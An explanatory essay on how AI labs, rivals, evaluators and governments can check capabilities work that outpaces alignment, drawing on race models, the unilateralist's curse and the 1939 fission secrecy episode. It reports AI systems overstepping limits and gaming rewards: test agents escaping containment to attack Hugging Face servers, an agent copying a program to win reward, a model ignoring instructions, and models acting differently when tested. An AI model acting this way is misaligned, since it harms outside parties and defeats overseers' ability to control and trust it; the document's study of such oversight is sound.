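# Peer review and institutional checks on AI capabilities work that outruns alignment

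## What are AI builders asked to check in each other's work?

Some people at AI labs, the companies and institutes that train advanced AI models, think their field is making these systems more capable faster than it is learning to make them safe. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who heads the AI lab Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down until safety research catches up, and the heads of two competing labs joined him the same day, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. Builders who hold that view need a way to restrain one another. The usual way is a check, which is a review by someone other than the people doing the work. The review can delay, change or stop the work, or expose it to others who can. A check is useful if it finds a problem in time and someone then stops the work.

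### Capabilities work and alignment

Capabilities work is research and engineering that makes AI systems able to do more. One example is a large run of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks repeatedly and each success is rewarded, strengthening the behaviour that led to it. The Free Press Journal reported in *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* that OpenAI, the lab that makes ChatGPT, was holding back its largest planned run of this kind in August 2026.

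Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, and verifying that it does. Verification is a large part of the work because a model can behave well when observed and badly elsewhere. In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to give outside firms, including Apollo Research, access to its systems. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo will examine selected models, some of them unreleased, for the ability to "covertly work against their developers' intentions", and will assess whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. Neither task would make a model better at mathematics or programming.

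Plenty of research is harder to classify. Goodfire, another of the four firms, will analyse OpenAI's models during training, both to debug them and to study their alignment. An engineer who can see why a training run is going wrong can fix it and end up with a stronger model. The same analysis may also show that the model is picking up an unwanted habit.

OpenAI found that an agent it was training (a model that carries out a many-step task on its own, using software tools) had copied a program it was supposed to recreate. The agent got hold of the original, copied the answer and received the reward, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Correcting that reward is alignment work, since the developers wanted the agent to rebuild the program. It is arguably capabilities work too, since rewarding a model for copying makes it less likely to learn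 to program.

Alignment research may also depend on AI capabilities. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, thinks human alignment researchers are too scarce and too slow. He hopes that AI systems will do much of the research, which they would have to be capable enough to do. He therefore wants any restraint on AI development to leave room for the alignment research it is meant to allow time for. A reviewer who approved everything labelled "safety" and blocked everything labelled "capabilities" would misjudge many cases.

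### Safety first, and what Bostrom meant by it

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom made an early and very general argument for preferring safety work. He starts from the premise that bans are weak. If a technology is feasible and has large commercial potential, somebody will probably build it, because the world has many independent powers and limited surveillance. A leaky ban may work well enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but a single breach could be terminal if the banned technology is a machine that copies itself in the natural environment.

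Bostrom thought people can influence how fast technologies arrive and perhaps in what order. He proposed a policy he called differential technological development, under which society should slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biotechnology, that means promoting vaccines, protective gear and sensors while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible. The order matters because it is extremely hard to stop a technology from spreading further once many parties have it.

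The rule puts alignment ahead of capabilities when applied within AI research, but Bostrom did not apply it that way. In the same passage, he listed superintelligence among the technologies "especially worth promoting". He argued that people would have to face its dangers at some point regardless, and that having it early would help against other threats, such as destructive nanotechnology. He was proposing a principle about the order in which to develop technologies, not calling for AI to slow down, and anyone who cites him in support of a slowdown leaves out how he applied the principle himself.

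The principle is also hard to apply to work with mixed effects. Bostrom classed developments that advance offence and defence equally as "neutral" from a security perspective, except when responsible countries make them. Research that helps both debugging and alignment closely resembles this category. To apply the principle, a reviewer has to estimate how much a project will add to each side, usually before anyone has the results.

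Carlsmith distinguishes two things that the rule combines: safety progress, which is getting better at making AI safe, and capability restraint, which is slowing or stopping development. An AI lab can make a lot of safety progress without restraining its development at all. He also distinguishes restraint by a single lab, which needs nobody's agreement, from collective restraint, in which several actors slow down under an agreement or an outside rule. A lab that slows down alone will fall behind once it has used up any lead it has. He supports work on restraint but disagrees with advocates who want the safety community to drop technical research for it.

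### Correct, or ready to go ahead?

In journal peer review, referees read a finished manuscript and judge whether the methods and evidence support the conclusions. They are not asked whether the work should go ahead yet, which is what a builder who worries that capabilities are outrunning alignment wants to know. A paper on a new training method may be sound even though the method could produce models that nobody knows how to control.

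Bostrom proposed a check of this other type for physics, in which a public watchdog could have the authority to commission peer review of potentially hazardous experiments in advance. He wrote in 2002 that such reviews were ad hoc and often relied on the integrity of researchers with a personal stake in the experiment going forward. His reviewers would still be experts reading a technical case, but they would read it before the experiment and be asked whether it should go ahead, with "no, not yet" as a possible answer.

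In AI, the technical case increasingly takes the form of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for the next step. OpenAI says it has introduced safety cases. Carlsmith thinks that if a private company may be risking everyone's life, its safety case should be at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight. He also thinks the law should forbid the company to proceed until a neutral third party certifies that it has met clear standards. He says this is vastly more than AI companies currently have to do.

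### Four points at which a check can act

The earliest point for review is the start of a project, which is when Bostrom's watchdog would check it. People lose least by stopping then, because they haven't yet put much money or reputation into the project. But the reviewer has only a plan to look at, and AI developers often learn what a model can do only by training it.

The next chance to check a model is during training, when a reviewer can test it part-way through and a lab can hold a run back, as OpenAI did with its largest. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has described testing a model at intervals throughout its life, for instance when its scores on general benchmarks pass the previous best during training. It would also retest the model after changes made following release, such as linking it to a new tool.

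A check can also apply to the publication of a result. Unlike a product release, which a lab can withdraw, publication is close to irreversible because the lab cannot make other people forget a method. Bostrom's remark about shared technology applies directly here.

The last point is release, when the public or paying customers get the model, and labs and governments have put much of their effort there. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) set out which safeguards the lab requires for which capabilities. Systems at its "High" level needed sufficient safeguards before deployment. Only systems at the "Critical" level, where a model could open entirely new routes to severe harm, also needed them during development.

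Between training and release, a lab's own staff spend a long time testing the model and using it for their work. Events in the summer of 2026 showed how much can happen during this period.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills. Agents in the test left their closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools and data, including the answers to the test. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the attack on 21 July. Axios reported that the agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

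Holland & Knight reports that around 1,200 agents were involved in the test and that hundreds of them attacked. Roughly 95 per cent ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, describe as already public. The incident therefore preceded release for only one of the two models, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes the intrusion primarily to that "internal-only" model.

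A review scheduled just before release would not have examined that model. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared the episode to a new aeroplane crashing on a test flight and landing on people who weren't passengers. The comparison appears in Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*, which lists other harms that could happen without a release. An employee could misuse a version without the usual guardrails, or an outsider could steal one. A model that writes research code could quietly distort the experiments meant to test its successor.

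Review just before release is still early enough to address the risk that a customer will use a model to help build a weapon. But a model's own actions could be dangerous earlier, during training, testing or internal use, and a review before release comes too late to prevent that.

Timing was only half of the problem, because OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble. In late May, an internal team noticed that agents were accessing the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and the on-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. OpenAI later wrote that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Hindsight does make warnings look clearer than they were, but the June alert was the second sign in about a month that agents were going where they should not, and the staff who saw it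 could have halted the test.

OpenAI has since moved its checks earlier. It says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that a model must pass one safety review to move from research to internal use and another to be released. It also says that it now monitors all internal use in which models have tools. This is OpenAI's description of its own rules and doesn't show how strictly it applies them.

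### Who can look, and who can stop the work

Colleagues see the most of each other's work, and see it first. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group may review decisions about whether protections are sufficient, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. Colleagues can also stop a model from being used. In 2026, OpenAI withdrew an unreleased model from internal use until researchers could control it better, after it had ignored instructions and posted its benchmark results publicly. According to Transformer, no law required the withdrawal, and it slowed the company's own work. The public heard about this at least ten weeks later.

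However, access does not guarantee that anyone looks. Anthropic discovered that its models had broken into three outside companies only when it reviewed its records after OpenAI's disclosure. The break-ins were months old by then, according to Freedman and Hadfield.

Rival labs have the expertise to check each other's work, but they see much less of it. iAfrica's *OpenAI and Anthropic Partner on Rare Joint Safety Tests* recounts that when the two labs tested each other's models in 2025, each gave the other special access to versions with fewer built-in safeguards. The access ran through an API, an interface for sending a model requests and reading its replies. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) reports that the labs discussed a binding agreement for further tests in 2026, but does not present it as complete. The agreement would have covered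 commercially available models, so the rival would have tested them only after training and release. A rival can report what it finds, but it has no authority over the other lab's decisions. Competitors that agree to slow down together also risk breaking US antitrust law, because a court might treat this as an agreement to restrict output.

Independent evaluators can get more access than rival labs, if the lab under review allows it. OpenAI's four evaluators may receive source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved part-way through training. One of them, the evaluation organisation METR, will assess OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo Research (2026) gives a reason for wanting this access. A model that can tell when it is being tested may behave more safely than it does in use, so good answers through an API prove less than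 they seem to. Outside evaluators get evidence and, usually, a chance to publish. Even that is in dispute for embedded evaluators, who work inside a lab with access close to that of its staff, as The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes. ITPro's account of the November agreements mentions no power to halt a training run.

The state is the only checker that could compel a lab to stop, and in the United States it has claimed little of that power. Under an executive order of June 2026, developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order explicitly rules out mandatory licensing, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Conner (2026) nonetheless calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system in *The Many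 Open Questions*, and points out that the administration has not published the framework. The government also has little capacity to examine models. Its AI testing centre has about 10 million dollars a year and no permanent head, and has stopped publishing its research, according to El Comercio's *Crece la preocupación por la seguridad de la IA en EE. UU*.

Governments see little of the models that AI companies use internally. California requires the largest developers to file regular reports on the risks of internal use, but a single adviser reviews them, and Transformer found nothing in the law that would let the governor force a company to act. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that European reporting rules may not cover the internal model behind most of the attack. California sued OpenAI in November over that incident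 and others, which is a way to punish a lab afterwards.

Two bills in Congress would give the government a larger role in checking AI developers' work. The American AI Security Act, introduced in November, would require developers to submit powerful models to the National Security Agency for a 30-day review, which could be extended by another 30 days. Developers would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before deploying a model, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. MeriTalk describes the review as happening before release, so a model used internally for research could still cause harm before it was reviewed. The FRONTIER Act would instead license outside organisations to judge whether a lab's safety framework, its published rules on risks and safeguards, keeps catastrophic risk within acceptable bounds. Illinois will require less when its audits begin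 in 2028. Its auditors will check whether a lab follows its own safety plan, but will not have to judge whether the plan is adequate.

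## Why would a careful builder need someone else's check?

Theorists have found two reasons why careful AI builders can still end up doing dangerous work. They make honest mistakes, which matter more when many labs can act alone, and they compete with one another. The head of a lab who already worries about safety may still see little point in submitting to a check, since the lab gives up time and some control over its own work, and the obvious people to check are the reckless and the greedy.

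### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, studied honest mistakes. Suppose several people could each take a step that would affect everybody, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. All of them want what is best for everyone, and each will act if they think the step would do more good than harm. Some will overestimate the step's value and others will underestimate it. If the step is in fact harmful, one person who mistakenly thinks it would do more good than harm is enough to make it happen. The unilateralist's curse is the tendency for harmful acts to happen in this way.

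One of their examples is the arrival of wild rabbits in Australia. Many people could have introduced them before 1859, when a grazier named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two, reportedly thinking a few rabbits could do little harm. The rabbits multiplied and became the country's most reviled pest.

The unilateralist's curse is named after the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who has most overestimated what the item is worth. More bidders make a large overestimate more likely. In the same way, the most optimistic lab decides whether a project happens, and the more labs there are, the more optimistic that lab tends to be.

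A simple example shows the effect. Suppose five AI labs are each considering the same harmful project, whose true value to the world is −1. No lab knows this. Each lab's estimate equals the true value plus a random error, drawn independently from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1. A lab proceeds if its estimate is above zero, which requires an error greater than +1. This happens 16 per cent of the time.

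Each lab therefore holds back with probability 0.84, and all five hold back with probability 0.84⁵, or 0.42, which leaves a 58 per cent chance that at least one goes ahead. With four labs, the chance is about half. In general, if each of N labs would wrongly proceed with probability p, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which approaches certainty as N grows.

No lab in this example is selfish or unusually careless. A lab's head could look back over a long record of decisions, find that they were right 84 per cent of the time, and conclude that the lab needed no supervision. The trouble comes from the rule that any one lab can act alone. Different rules give very different results, both for this project and for a good one worth +1:

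| Who decides | Bad project (−1) goes ahead | Good project (+1) goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| One lab, on behalf of all | 16% | 84% |
| Any one of five | 58% | over 99.9% |
| A majority of five | 3% | 97% |
| All five must agree | 0.01% | 42% |

Requiring unanimity almost always stops the bad project, but it also blocks the good one more often than not. Bostrom and colleagues treat a veto as the reverse of the same problem, because one overly pessimistic member can stop something valuable. They point to the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution. A majority rule handles both projects well in this example, partly because the example is symmetrical. People who thought a mistake would be irreversible might still prefer unanimity and accept the loss of good projects.

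The size of the labs' errors also matters. If the project's true value were −3 and the errors stayed the same, the chance that at least one of the five labs would proceed would be less than 1 per cent, because labs would rarely misjudge a project that badly. So the curse applies mainly to projects whose harm is hard to see in advance, as it often is in capabilities work.

### Can a lab correct for the curse by itself?

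A careful lab can in principle correct for its own overestimate of a project's value. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that it imagine being the only lab in favour, because that is when its decision makes the difference. If every other lab has considered the project and declined, the one still in favour has probably overestimated it. The lab should therefore require an estimate well above zero before proceeding. In a case they calculate, where the values of possible projects are spread around zero with a standard deviation of 1, the best minimum estimate for each lab is 0.54 with two labs and 1 with four.

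When four labs all use a bar of 1, the chance that at least one of them undertakes the project worth −1 falls from about 50 per cent to 9 per cent. A project worth +1 still goes ahead 94 per cent of the time, because only one lab has to approve it.

But this depends on what the other labs do. If just one of the four keeps its bar at zero, the chance that the bad project goes ahead rises to 21 per cent. Each lab also needs to know roughly how many others could do the same thing and how wrong their estimates tend to be. Bostrom and colleagues think that real people often won't be able to reason this way.

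They propose instead that labs keep their own opinions but let the group decide, or "comply in action, defy in thought". Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the group's tallest member decide, would cut the chance of the bad project going ahead from 58 per cent to 16. But nobody would accept that rule, and it would offer no protection against that person's mistakes, so a majority vote is easier to defend.

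It is less clear who should vote. A vote limited to those able to carry out the project leaves out anyone who could have acquired that ability but decided the project was a bad idea. In AI, a vote among the leading labs would leave out researchers who had declined to build powerful models because they thought it too dangerous. The vote would be biased towards going ahead before anyone had looked at the evidence. Bostrom and colleagues also doubt that a party should have a vote if it intends to ignore the outcome.

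One objection to this deference is that many valuable changes came from mavericks whose contemporaries disapproved of them. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, and most of his colleagues with access would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues concede that conformity might not have improved the historical record, and the essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* emphasizes this concession. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies discouraged independent action so strongly that a bias in its favour may have been useful. Science now rewards originality and being first, so that discouragement may no longer be there to offset the bias.

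The labs in the worked example never talk to one another, but real labs can pool what they know before anyone decides. Bostrom and colleagues recommend trying this first. It can fail if the labs cannot identify everyone involved, if the information is itself dangerous to share, or if people who have seen the same facts still disagree.

### When every lab makes the same mistake

The worked example assumes that the labs' errors are independent. If all five make exactly the same error, they always agree, so neither a vote nor a veto helps. The bad project then goes ahead 16 per cent of the time under every rule in the table.

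Real labs probably fall somewhere in between. If the correlation between any two labs' errors is 0.5, the labs tend to be wrong on the same occasions, so the chance that at least one proceeds falls from 58 per cent to 41. This makes acting alone somewhat less dangerous. But group review becomes much less useful, because the chance that a majority approves the bad project rises from 3 per cent to 11.

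Correlated errors make agreement look more reassuring than it is. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulates panels of advisers who are each right 70 per cent of the time. If 14 such advisers erred independently, all of them would be wrong together about five times in 100 million. When the simulated scores behind their answers had a correlation of 0.5, this happened about 1.5 per cent of the time. The advisers were synthetic, so the simulation does not measure how correlated the judgements of AI labs are.

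Labs can make the same mistakes because they build similar models by similar methods, and all of them would profit if the next model turned out to be safe. For example, if a model behaves well only when it detects that it is being tested, five labs that run the same kind of test will reach the same wrong conclusion.

This affects the choice of reviewer, because one reviewer with different blind spots can be worth more than four extra labs with the same ones. Suppose the five labs share one error but must also convince an outsider, who is no more accurate than they are but whose error is independent of theirs. The bad project now passes only 2.5 per cent of the time (0.16 × 0.16), although the good one passes 71 per cent of the time instead of 84.

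### Racing to the precipice

Everyone in the unilateralist's curse wants the best outcome for the world. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, asked what happens when developers also care about who gets there first. In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI system, and three quantities describe each team:

- Its capability, *c*, is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ.
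- Its safety level, *s*, is the team's own choice, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- Its enmity, *e*, measures how much it minds another team winning. At 0 it doesn't care who succeeds, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Each team's score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow the team down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. The losers' precautions make no difference to the outcome. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0.

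Enmity in this sense doesn't require hostility, because a lab's leaders might believe they would handle the technology responsibly and their rivals would not. A strong sense of responsibility could therefore lead a careful builder to cut precautions.

The model predicts a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own. If no team knows anybody's capability, including its own, each weighs the slightly better chance of winning that comes from skimping on safety against the slightly greater risk of disaster if it wins. With *n* teams and enmity *e*, the two balance at a safety level of *s* = μ/(*en*), up to the maximum of 1. Safety falls with more enmity or more teams and rises with μ, because when μ is large, capability decides the race and a team gains little by skimping.

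Armstrong and colleagues also considered teams that know only their own capability, and teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for three sample cases:

| Case | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | Everyone's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1, μ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, μ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

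In the first case, full knowledge turns a safe race into one with a 42 per cent chance of disaster, because the leading team can now see how close its rival is. If the gap between them is Δ and the leader's safety is *s*, the rival could overtake by reducing its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. To deter this, the leader has to lower its safety to Δ/*e*. With full enmity (*e* = 1) and a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety is only 0.2, so the race ends in disaster four times out of five.

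The last row is an exception to the idea that more information always makes things worse. When enmity is low and skill counts for little, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than to know only their own. It is still safest for them to know no one's capability, including their own.

### What may a rival reviewer learn?

A lab that examines a competitor's unreleased model learns something about how capable it is. According to the 2013 model, that could make both labs less safe. The cross-testing deal that OpenAI and Anthropic discussed would largely have avoided this problem, because customers can already see what released models can do. But the earlier a rival reviews a model, the more useful the review is for safety and the more the rival learns about its competitor.

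The model doesn't show that rival review is harmful overall. A safety review is meant to inspect precautions, but the teams in the model learn only about one another's capabilities. They also choose their safety level once and can't respond to what a rival does later.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, drop that last assumption and reach nearly the opposite conclusion about information. In their model, two firms can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, *g*, slower than the firms' top speed. Once the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety, a disaster can permanently end both firms' profits. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's.

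The firms' choices depend on how dangerous racing is. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger as an effective hazard, the constant rate of disaster that would make endless racing as profitable as it is under the real, changing risk. Suppose α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is one half. If the effective hazard is below 0.5, the firms cannot sustain a safe pace, because either would gain by racing. Above 1, they can sustain it, and endless racing by both is no longer an equilibrium. Between those values, each firm is willing to slow down if the other does and will race if the other races, so either pattern can last.

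In that middle range, a leader gains nothing by setting a good example to a rival determined to race. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows until its rival catches up earns 1.5 per cent less than one that races from the start. The loss is small, but enough to keep a profit-maximising firm racing. A check might help most here, by giving each firm reason to believe that the other has slowed down.

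Fudenberg and Koh then let firms hide their internal models until deployment, so a firm that breaks an understanding can build up a lead before its rival notices. The length of this delay doesn't matter when the risk is low, because firms race anyway, or when the risk is high enough that they can keep to a safe pace regardless. At intermediate levels of risk, they can do so only if the delay is short, so secrecy makes cooperation harder.

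The two results are compatible. If the labs have not agreed to slow down, a leader that knows a rival's capability can work out how much safety it must give up to stay ahead. If they have agreed, the labs can use the same knowledge to check whether anyone is cheating. This suggests using a reviewer who can quickly report that a lab has exceeded an agreed limit without telling its competitors how the model works or exactly how good it is. A rival lab could serve as this reviewer only if it kept its reviewers apart from its developers.

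### Punishing an unsafe rival

A builder who learns that a rival is neglecting safety might try to punish that rival. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, modelled developers who punish unsafe competitors even though doing so also sets them back. They suggest that punishment could mean reporting misconduct to the authorities or the media, or refusing to share knowledge and collaborate.

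In each round of the race, a team develops either safely or unsafely. Safe work costs money and moves the team forward one step, while unsafe work is free and moves it *s* steps, where *s* is greater than 1. Teams earn a little in every round, but the main prize goes to whoever finishes first. An unsafe winner may suffer a disaster and lose everything. The model is evolutionary, meaning that teams tend to copy whichever strategy has been earning more.

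If unsafe work is one and a half times as fast as safe work, the model has three zones:

- If the chance of disaster is above 78 per cent, safe development spreads without any help.
- Between 33 and 78 per cent, all teams would do better if everyone were safe, but unsafe development spreads anyway.
- Below 33 per cent, unsafe development spreads and also gives the teams a better average return.

Punishment is useful in the middle zone. Han and colleagues add teams that always develop safely. After a rival takes an unsafe step, these teams slow it down, which also slows them down. This works best when the punisher loses little speed and the rival loses a lot, but it can work even when both lose the same amount. If the prize is large and the punishment stops both teams completely, punishers have the advantage over unsafe teams throughout the middle zone.

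However, peer punishment doesn't reliably last. Once the unsafe teams have gone, teams that punish do no better than safe teams that don't, so the population can drift towards not punishing. Unsafe teams can then return, and the cycle starts again. A check that depends on volunteers may therefore weaken while it seems unnecessary.

In the lowest zone, punishment does harm. If punishing others takes little from the punisher and is very effective, punishers take over even though the teams would have earned more by moving fast. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation. But they count only the developers' own gains and losses. If a disaster would also hurt people outside the race, a 30 per cent risk could be profitable for the teams but unacceptable to society. The zone where punishment suppresses useful work is then smaller than in the model.

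Han and colleagues also tested rewards, with safe teams helping other safe teams move faster. Rewards don't cause over-regulation, but they are usually weaker than punishment in the middle zone. They therefore prefer rewards when nobody knows how risky a technology is, and punishment when people can establish early that the risk is high. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) explores another option, in which two teams may promise each other to act safely and face punishment if they break the promise. Teams that never made the promise aren't punished, so the penalty falls on a narrower group.

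Catching unsafe teams achieves little by itself in these models. *To regulate or not* (2019), which introduced the basic race, includes a chance that an unsafe team is caught and loses that round's earnings. Han and colleagues report that their results hold with this penalty added. When the final prize is very large, losing a round's earnings matters little to a team as long as it keeps its speed.

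*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) offers a test of whether people behave as these models predict. In the experiment, 338 online participants played a similar race in pairs. Unsafe choices paid more and gave faster progress, but a winner who had made them could lose everything, with a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. The researchers had predicted in advance that people would play more safely at 90 per cent than at 60, and that a person's general attitude to risk would predict their choices, but the data supported neither prediction.

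They then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that participants copied their opponents. When the two players were level and a participant had just played safe, an unsafe move by the opponent raised the odds that the participant would play unsafe next by more than 80 per cent. The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. Participants who were ahead tended to play more safely after both players had played safe, but this was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. The researchers found these patterns after their main predictions had failed, in a short game for small sums, so the patterns are better treated as leads for further experiments than as evidence about AI companies. The copying is consistent with the idea that one lab's unsafe behaviour can spread to others that would have preferred to be careful.

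### What a check has to change

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models what labs would do if somebody inspected their safety work but let them choose their speed. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to use for capabilities research. Faster research brings it closer to a commercial prize, but all the labs share the risk of catastrophe, so each one takes into account only part of the danger it adds.

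Three competing labs get through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule designed to maximise their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the risk would be 4 per cent. Requiring every lab to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety, five times the baseline, reduces the risk only to 54 per cent if the labs can still race. Audits may also improve safety work, but each lab still gains as much as before from going faster. A single lab that slows down alone does much less good than a common rule, because its rivals slow down only part of the way.

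Gan's percentages illustrate a scenario and are not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also set the labs' racing speed first, then chose a strength of competition that would produce it, so the model cannot prove that competition is what drives real labs. The contrast between inspecting safety and limiting speed is more robust, and it agrees with the finding that exposure alone does little in Han's races.

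Gan finds that labs would also slow down if they published every capability finding immediately. Hurrying can't put a lab ahead if its rivals get everything it discovers right away. This is compatible with the 2013 result about information, in which knowing that a rival is close behind gives a lab a reason to hurry. In practice, publication comes with delays and exceptions. It would also spread dangerous methods to anyone willing to use them, which brings back the unilateralist's curse.

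The number of labs matters in both kinds of model. More labs mean more chances for an honest mistake. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed. In a large enough market, it finds, firms will race to build human-level AI even when they expect that achieving it will leave them worse off. Such firms would benefit from a rule that held them all back, but none would gain by following it alone.

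Under these models, a check must cover every lab that could do the dangerous work, and at least some of the reviewers must make different mistakes from the builders. The check must be able to slow a lab down as well as criticise it. It must also detect a breach before the offender has built a useful lead, while revealing as little as possible to competitors about how to catch up. AI labs have mostly relied on voluntary measures, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found limited evidence that these remain effective over the long term.

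A check also requires a reasonable estimate of the danger, because the same penalty can prevent a disaster in one of Han's zones and block useful work in another. Fudenberg and Koh's firms know how great the danger is, but real labs have to estimate it, and they may all be too optimistic. If so, they would race even where, with better information, they could have sustained a slower pace out of self-interest. A reviewer with convincing evidence of greater danger could change what the labs wanted to do, even without the authority to stop them.

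## Have scientists held back dangerous research until it was better understood?

Physicists and biologists have sometimes agreed to hold back research, even though competition gives them good reasons not to wait for one another. Physicists tried to keep nuclear fission research secret in 1939, but their first attempt failed within weeks. Biologists have since called for halts to some work on recombinant DNA, bird flu, human embryos and mirror-image bacteria, and some of the resulting halts lasted a year or more. A halt that lasts until stated conditions are met is called a moratorium.

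### Fission and the French refusal

In 1933, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard realised that atoms that released two particles when hit by one could sustain a chain reaction of enormous power. He soon began to worry about bombs, and by 1935 he was proposing that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. Weart (1976), in *Scientists with a secret*, recounts that leading British physicists thought his chain reaction unworkable, as the version he then had in mind was.

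In January 1939, Szilard learned that uranium atoms split when neutrons hit them. If each split released more than one new neutron, the reaction could spread. He asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep such work secret, and Fermi replied "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being cautious, Fermi by playing down an unlikely possibility and Szilard by assuming the worst and preparing for it. Szilard's worry was unusual, since the discovery of fission prompted relatively little moral reflection that year, according to Badash (1986).

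In February, Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led a rival group in Paris, that he would cable if the Americans agreed on any restrictions. Two days later, Fermi wrote to Joliot-Curie without mentioning secrecy. When no cable came for weeks, the French assumed that the Americans had dropped the idea, and in March they published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

The Columbia physicists had just found the same thing. On 15 March, as they finished writing up their results, German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard pressed his colleagues to withhold their papers. Fermi disagreed but said he would accept a majority decision, which is close to what Bostrom and colleagues would later recommend. He asked the *Physical Review* to delay printing.

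Szilard and his friends then drew up a fuller plan. Authors would still send their papers to journals, to establish who had made a discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange results privately. Two prominent British physicists supported the plan, and a group in Washington promised to cooperate. Niels Bohr agreed to it, although he doubted that fission could cause a devastating explosion.

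Joliot-Curie refused to join the pact in early April. He believed in open science, and his group might have trouble raising money for nuclear power if others published first. The French also didn't expect everyone to keep to the pact, which, as far as they knew, came from two refugees on the edge of Columbia's scientific community. A news report had also led them to think that the Washington group had already announced the key result. Szilard explained that the group had seen only stray neutrons, too few to sustain a chain reaction, but the French published anyway.

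Columbia then released its papers, about a month after submitting them. On 22 April, the French published an estimate that each fission released between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments. Weart concludes that the French paper set off official research programmes in both countries and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

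This resembles the unilateralist's curse, because one group could undo everyone else's restraint. But the French also doubted that the others would hold back. Weart suggests they might have found the plan more plausible if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them about it.

### The 1940 committee

A US government history, OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, says that self-censorship largely collapsed when Joliot-Curie refused to take part. It revived in America a year later. In February 1940 Szilard withheld his paper on nuclear reactors. That spring he persuaded Louis Turner, a Princeton physicist, to delay publishing a paper that predicted reactors could produce a new element that would also split. The element was plutonium, and Turner had not realised that he was describing the easiest route to a bomb.

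The government declined to help. At a meeting in April, an admiral suggested that the scientists censor themselves as much as they thought necessary. In June the *Physical Review* printed a paper from Berkeley describing the first step towards Turner's element, and physicists as far away as Britain protested.

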